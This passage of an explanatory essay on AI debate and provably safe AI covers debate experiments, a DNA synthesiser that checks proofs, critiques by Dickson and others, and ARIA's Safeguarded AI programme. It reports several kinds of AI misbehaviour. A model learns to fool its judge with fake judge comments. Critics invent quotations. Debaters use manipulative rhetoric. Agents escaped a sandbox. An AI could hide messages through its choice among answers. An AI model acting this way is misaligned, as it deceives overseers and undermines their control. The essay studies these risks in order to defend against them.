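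A debater can also win people over through style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories, in which one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length or logical fallacies, or tried to create a lasting early impression. This moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. The study included only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect of ordinary rhetoric may be smaller. But training a debater to win would similarly select for rhetoric that sways judges.

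There is some evidence about when an opponent helps on tasks with a checkable answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A critic said whether it agreed with each answer. Compared with consultancy, this raised a score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit. This was a mild test, because the critic was free to agree and nobody assigned it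 a false position to defend.

Training puts more pressure on the judge, since the debaters can learn its weaknesses. An early study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), reported a gain of four percentage points from such training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They compared three sources of reward:

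| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The weaker judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| The weaker judge, after reading a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The more important difference came later in training, when the model without a critic learned to fool the judge, often by inserting comments made to look as if they came from the judge. Its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak, though the critics were not especially honest. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, critics invented quotations and errors. Letting the first model reply partly offset the damage.

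None of these experiments tests an adversarially long argument. Carro's debaters had three turns of at most 100 words each, and the detective debates had six speeches. Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. The model could write a solution of any length, but the judge read all of it, and the design didn't require the solution to contain an error that the critic couldn't find. Without the caps, critics won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer texts. A test of obfuscated arguments would have to remove the caps, and today's AI judges might then fail before obfuscation became the problem. The main evidence on obfuscation is still the debates between people that Barnes and Christiano ran.

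### A verdict in place of a proof

Debate can address whether advice is safe for a patient without anyone having to define "safe advice" or model the patient's body. Suppose Alice recommends a medicine and Bob objects that it is dangerous with another drug the patient takes. Alice replies that this is true only at higher doses. The dispute is now about one line in the drug's leaflet, which a nurse can look up.

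Debate could also help find errors in the specification behind a formal proof. For example, if the definition of a collision left out the robot's arm, an opponent rewarded for finding faults could point that out, and a person would see at once that the objection is right.

A formal proof that passes a sound checker is correct whoever wrote it and whether or not anyone opposed it, but a debate's verdict depends on Bob. If he doesn't know that the combination of drugs is dangerous, or shares Alice's blind spot because both are copies of one model, nobody raises the danger. In the 2023 proposal, people judge debates only during training, and afterwards users trust Alice's answer as long as Bob doesn't point out a flaw. Like the reports of "none found" that Kang and Kim studied, his silence doesn't prove that there is no flaw.

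The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is weaker in another way, because it holds only on average over many questions. A system can answer 99 per cent of them correctly, meet the guarantee and still be wrong about an action that does irreversible harm.

The result of a debate also depends on the person who answers the last question. The doubly-efficient protocol allows for judges who disagree at random, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some kinds of question. Asking more people reduces random errors, but it does much less to correct a preference for jargon or long speeches that most of them share.

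## A DNA synthesiser that demands a safety proof

The human judge is a weak point in any scheme that ends with a human verdict. Tegmark and Omohundro expect powerful AI systems to persuade, bribe or blackmail the people in charge, so they want machines to enforce safety rules without needing human approval at the moment of action. One of their examples is the DNA synthesiser, a laboratory machine that builds DNA molecules from sequences written in the letters A, C, G and T.

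The proposal starts from a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Its safeguards would stop this attack at every stage. The design software would produce only what was provably safe for humans, data-centre chips would run only certified AI programs, and the synthesiser and the drones would operate only with a proof of safety.

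Each of these devices would contain a *provable contract*, secure hardware that checks a formal specification before it lets the device act. The hardware would store cryptographic keys and erase them if its sensors detected tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an attacker could use this feature to disable a device. People would write the specifications, with AI helping to spot omissions.

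AI would also find the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro treat this as a search through strings of symbols, and they expect AI to speed it up by dividing proofs into parts. If a proof of 200 binary symbols splits into two independent halves, the number of candidates falls from 2^200 (about 1.6 × 10^60) to 2 × 2^100 (about 2.5 × 10^30). This saving requires the right intermediate statement, and finding it can be the hard part. But the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked in roughly this way.

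Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety requires a proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement can be proved from some axioms if it holds in every model of them, meaning every mathematical structure in which the axioms are true. From this and the fact that computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

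This is correct for a fully described machine with finite memory, although the proof may be about as long as a list of the machine's states. The theorem implies less for a machine in the outside world. If there is no proof, some model of the axioms contains a violation, but the real world may not be like that model. The axioms may leave out a certain protein, for instance, in which case they have models where it is harmless and models where it is deadly.

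### Specification, world model and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, presents a more general version of the proposal. This version has three components, which are a specification, a world model and a verifier. The verifier has to produce a guarantee that an AI's output meets the specification according to the world model, so it does a prover's work as well as a checker's.

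Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody understands to a description formally derived from the laws of physics. Verification ranges from a few improvised tests to a proof short enough for people to read.

The scheme also allows weaker guarantees than a proof that nothing will go wrong. Martinez Suñe stresses this in reply to critics who think it promises a failure rate of zero. One is a proof that the probability of a violation is below some number. A weaker one is an estimate that provably approaches a correct bound as the computation continues, but can be badly wrong if the computation stops early.

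The world model may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is one in a million, the chance that no step fails is 99.9 per cent over 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent over a million. The calculation also requires ε to hold for whatever steps an attacker chooses. Measuring how often a sensor fails at random doesn't establish that, because a customer who wants a dangerous molecule may choose orders that make a failure more likely.

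### Two claims about one machine

Tegmark and Omohundro want designs that are provably safe for humans. Dalrymple and colleagues list synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easy early goals, but they also describe an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound. Ruling out certain pathogens is very different from showing that any given sequence is safe, and much of the argument about these proposals depends on which goal people have in mind.

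The narrow claim is that the machine can't print any sequence on a fixed list L. Let Prints(x, s, w) mean that the machine, given the orders x, has produced a molecule containing the sequence w after s steps. The claim is then

∀x ∀s ∀w ∈ L ¬Prints(x, s, w).

This is a universal statement, like those about programs. There are 4^200 (about 2.6 × 10^120) possible orders of 200 letters, too many to test, but an invariant covers them all.

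As a toy example, suppose the only forbidden sequence is GAT. The controller keeps a counter of how much of GAT the latest letters match, which is 1 after a G and 2 after GA. When the counter is at 2, the controller blocks T. The invariant is "the counter is correct and GAT has not appeared". It holds at the start, when the machine has printed nothing and the counter is 0, and every letter the controller allows preserves it. It rules out a violation because it includes the condition that GAT has not appeared.

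A program that can handle any list needs only one such proof, which covers every list and orders of every length, so adding sequences to the list doesn't make the proof longer. Covering near matches needn't make it longer either. A sequence of 200 letters has more than 10^21 variants that differ from it in at most ten places, far too many to list, but a short program can count the differing letters, and a single proof about that program covers every variant.

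A full proof of the narrow claim needs three parts:

- The screening program gives the right answer for every list and every order.
- Every command to the chemical hardware passes through the screening program, and no other software can alter the program or the list.
- The hardware adds the letter that the controller asked for.

The first two parts are ordinary software verification, and their length depends mainly on the size of the controller. The third describes valves and chemicals. It is a premise of the proof, and engineers have to support it with measurements. An attacker may also target the hardware that runs the software. For example, repeatedly reading certain memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring ones. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have hacked formally verified systems through the hardware's physical properties.

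The second part is easy to get wrong in a real machine. Kang and Kim point out that a monitor contains a program only if every path out of the program passes through the monitor. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a tested sandbox because the deployed system had a way out that was missing from its designers' model.

The broad claim is that a sequence w will harm no one. One could try to write it as

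∀u ∈ U ∀a ∈ A ∀t ≤ T ¬Harm(F(u, a, w, t)).

Here U is the set of possible states of people's bodies and surroundings, A is the set of things somebody might do with the molecule, and F gives the resulting state of the world at time t, up to a limit T. Nobody has formally defined F or Harm, so the claim isn't yet a statement in any theory and has no shortest proof.

| | "It cannot print anything on the list" | "This sequence will harm no one" |
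|---|---|---|
| Cases the proof must cover | All orders | All bodies, surroundings and uses |
| Premises | The code, the circuits and the valves | Biology and human behaviour |
| Forbidden outcome | A match between two texts | Harm, which has no agreed formal definition |
| Length of the proof | Grows with the controller's code | Undefined until somebody supplies F and Harm |

Omohundro has in mind a list of permitted sequences, which a biosafety board could approve and sign cryptographically, and a machine that prints only those. He says that he and Tegmark were not proposing an automatic test of which sequences are safe for humans. The proof for this machine would be much like the one for a machine with a forbidden list. The main difference is that this machine would refuse an unfamiliar sequence, which a machine with a forbidden list would print.

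The board would still have to judge each sequence without a proof, and a researcher with a harmless new sequence would have to wait for the board's decision. Using a digital signature also requires assuming that signatures are hard to forge, which nobody has proved. Omohundro accepts that designers must take such assumptions as axioms and recommends using as few as possible.

### Testing whether a virus can enter a cell

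Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 scheme, describes a claim of intermediate difficulty in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, she argues, one doesn't have to predict the course of an illness. It is enough to take each protein that the virus encodes and each protein on the surface of human cells, and to model whether the first could get the virus into the cell. The model needs to cover only a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. The claim is

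∀p ∈ P(w) ∀m ∈ M ¬Entry(p, m),

where P(w) is the set of viral proteins and M is the set of surface proteins. With invented figures of 30 viral proteins and 5,000 surface proteins, there are 150,000 cases. The proof might be long, but its length would grow only with the product of the two numbers.

Ammann calls this a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it should reject every dangerous sequence but may also reject some harmless ones. For example, it would reject some useful gene therapies, because they also have to enter cells.

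Whether the test is sound depends on biology. Two proteins might be dangerous only in combination, and checking them separately would miss this. A sequence can also cause harm without being a virus. Ammann would combine the test with other measures, such as preparing an antibody against each potential threat and refusing to synthesise anything for which no antibody is possible. She says all this is beyond current capabilities, though she expects AI to help.

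### Dickson's five limitations

Andrew Dickson published a critique of both papers in 2024, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* partly answers it. Dickson accepts that AI will probably help find proofs. Most of his objections concern the models that the proofs are about.

| Limitation | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| Guarantees will cover rough approximations of the world, over short periods | Modelling |
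| The most serious threats are too complex to model | Modelling, and length if the proof relies on simulation |
| Good enough data about the starting conditions won't be available | Modelling |
| AI that can overcome these problems will come too late | The time and labour needed to build models |
| Verifying a guarantee about a real machine will require continuous inspection | Whether the model matches the machine |

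Dickson illustrates the first limitation with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to rule out software failures caused by certain internal bugs. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent.

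On the second limitation, he argues that the only precise way to predict what a new virus does to a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, made of about two billion atoms. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even if those cells were equally simple and never interacted, simulating one body for one year would take almost 10^18 times as much computation.

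The third limitation is that such a simulation would need accurate starting data. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

The simulation figures are about length, and a proof can sometimes do without simulation. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, position x and velocity v, and the spring has stiffness k, then m·dv/dt = −kx. The energy is

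E = ½mv² + ½kx²,

and its rate of change is v(m·dv/dt + kx), which is always zero. The weight can therefore never be more than √(2E/k) from the middle. If k is 2 newtons per metre and E is 1 joule, this limit is 1 metre, whether one waits a minute or a thousand years.

The constant energy is an invariant, like evenness in the 64-bit counter example. Nobody knows of a comparable quantity that would show a body will survive a new virus. Another participant in the discussion doubted that complex minds have such neat simplifications. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail, but he answered that one can still constrain what they do and prove that they stay within the constraints.

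Ammann's reply about starting conditions is that a guarantee needs a true model, which is easier to get than an exact one. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows the temperature. She also mentions Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained in a simulation. The bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. As she acknowledges, this approximation has no proven limit on its error, so it is better evidence that simple models can be useful than that they can support a guarantee.

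She also thinks that guarantees over short periods can be enough if there is a reliable backup. Before an advanced controller takes its next steps, a verifier can check whether a simpler controller could still return the system to safety afterwards. If not, the simpler controller takes over. This suits a power grid or an aircraft. For a synthesiser, the backup can simply be to stop, but no backup can retrieve a molecule that has already left the laboratory.

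Dickson's fourth limitation has held up less well for software than for biology. He already expected AI to get better at proofs, but the AI-assisted proof of the xv6 kernel also exposed an error in the processor model it relied on. Living cells have no official specification to compare a model with. Ammann expects AI to draft such models and look for counterexamples to them. She wants people to review the results, because an AI that wrote the world model alone might build its own mistakes or aims into it.

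For the fifth limitation, Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptography that ties a proof to a particular device. These would show that nobody had swapped the proof or the device since the signing, but somebody would still have to inspect the circuits to check that they matched their description in the first place.

### Proving that software harms nothing elsewhere

A harmlessness claim can be hard to state even for ordinary software. In a discussion of Dickson's critique, one commenter who favours proof-carrying code asked how anyone could prove that a program's ordinary-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. The proof would have to rule out every indirect effect on every system the program might reach. The commenter thinks the corresponding claim about DNA would be much harder.

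If the safety claim covers all possible servers, it is false for any program that sends a message, because someone could write a server that fails when it receives that message. If it covers only the servers that exist, the proof needs an accurate description of each one, and the checker doesn't have their code. The first problem is therefore modelling the servers, and the length of the proof would become the problem if the checker had all the code.

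Omohundro's general answer to such worries is to design systems so that their safety can be verified, rather than try to verify whatever already exists. For the servers, this would mean that each server's owner, instead of the sender, would have to prove that no message can make the server misbehave. The seL4 kernel already has a guarantee of this kind.

Omohundro admits that the transition would be very difficult, because the old, unverified systems would stay vulnerable in the meantime. The approach also works only for things that people can redesign and replace with verified versions, such as a software company's server, so it doesn't apply to the human immune system.

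### Moving the problem into the world model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used library for testing software, raises both kinds of objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The objection about length and computation is that even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Omohundro agrees that verifying such a network directly is unlikely to be practical, and would instead have a simple gatekeeper check a proof about each output.

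The other objection is that somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why. According to the talk, asking for a proof that DNA is safe for humans amounts to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material found in people does.

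Dalrymple and colleagues reply to such objections that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. They add that every approach to AI safety relies on some beliefs about the world, and that writing these down lets others examine them. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a defender's model has to be right about every plan that might work, not just one that does, which is all an attacker needs. An AI could learn enough biology to do harm in one way without anyone, including the AI, knowing enough to rule out all the other ways.

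How useful it is to write down the assumptions depends on how much of the difficulty they contain. For the list-checking synthesiser, they concern valves, memory chips and a list of texts, which engineers can inspect and test. For the broad claim, nearly all the difficulty is in F and Harm, and proving the claim from them might be easy by comparison.

Omohundro estimates that a formal proof is roughly four to ten times as long as the informal argument behind it. If an engineer already has a good argument that a design is safe, an AI should therefore need only moderately more work to turn it into a formal proof. But nobody has even an informal argument that an arbitrary new DNA sequence is harmless.

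### Rules for cars and bridges

David Manheim defends a more modest position in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*. He aims to prove that, if certain assumptions hold, a car will not cause a crash. He draws on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for driving. He doesn't claim that anyone can prove a car will never crash, or that formal methods can solve AI safety in general.

A simplified rule shows how this works. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed v, one behind the other. The driver or computer in the rear car takes r seconds to react and then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car can brake at a rate of at most B. The rear car stops after a distance of at most vr + v²/2b, and the front car travels at least v²/2B. If B is at least as large as b, the cars can't collide while the gap between them is at least

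vr + v²/2b − v²/2B.

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with r = 0.5 seconds, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared, this comes to about 34 metres. The proof is a few lines of algebra and covers every speed. But if the front car hits a wall and stops at once, the proof's assumption about B is false, and the rear car needs 90 metres even though the proof is still valid.

A neural network can do the driving, because short, verified code can block any command that breaks the rules. Manheim would add measured failure rates for the sensors and a verified kernel to run the code on. Other drivers could still crash into the car, which he considers acceptable because people call a human driver safe without expecting the driver to prevent every collision.

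Manheim suggests a guarantee that the DNA synthesiser screens every order for possible misuse. This is easy to state formally, but it establishes only that the screening takes place, not that its results are correct. The same limitation applies to Carlson's ethical test for robots. Manheim would accept many false alarms to reduce the number of dangerous orders that get through.

Rules written for people may also fail when an adversary follows them. Omohundro points to bridges, which engineers build by rules that have proved very reliable. An AI could design a bridge and attach a formal proof that the design obeys every rule. A commenter replied that such rules assume a designer who wants the bridge to stand, and that a hostile designer could follow every rule and still build a bridge that collapses. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice is unlikely to withstand powerful adversaries.

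An AI can also pass hidden information through its choice among acceptable answers. If 1,024 plans all meet the specification, choosing one conveys ten bits, which could be part of a message or a hidden instruction. To prevent this, Ammann would require a proof that the accepted answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical tasks have only one acceptable answer, so she would also consider a limit on how much information the choice can carry. This requirement gives the prover another theorem to prove.

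Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit every task. It works best where the science is well understood and small disturbances don't grow out of control, as in managing electricity grids or supply chains. She doesn't recommend it for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and what share of economically valuable work would remain if the approach excluded everything that depends on human psychology.

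### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is a British research programme funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its funding is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple, first author on the 2024 scheme, initially led the programme and is now its technical adviser. Ammann is now its director.

The original plan, from early 2024, was to use frontier AI in business and safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient.

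AI had also advanced faster than the programme expected. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools that any capable model can use. In an interview published in November (ARIA, 2025), the programme's director recalled that the agency's chief executive agreed in a single call to stop selecting a team for the training work.

The tools are meant to let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together. The plan includes a database that can require a proof before it accepts a new entry. It would check only what had changed and let many agents work in parallel. For systems controlled by neural networks, where an ordinary proof may not be feasible, Ammann hopes that AI can learn certificates that extend the energy argument. Such a certificate could be a function that never increases while the system runs and is always higher in a forbidden state than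 at the start. Finding the function may be very hard, but a small checker only has to confirm that it has these properties.

As AI takes over more of the proof work, Ammann expects people to concentrate on reviewing specifications and assumptions. She also lists Dickson's fifth problem as still to be solved, because anyone who relies on a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system in question.

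The first applications will be in cybersecurity. ARIA invited teams to apply by 1 July 2026, either to build and verify security-critical components or to try to break them. It cancelled a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes, but existing projects will run to their scheduled end. In one of these, researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. The programme ends in late 2027.
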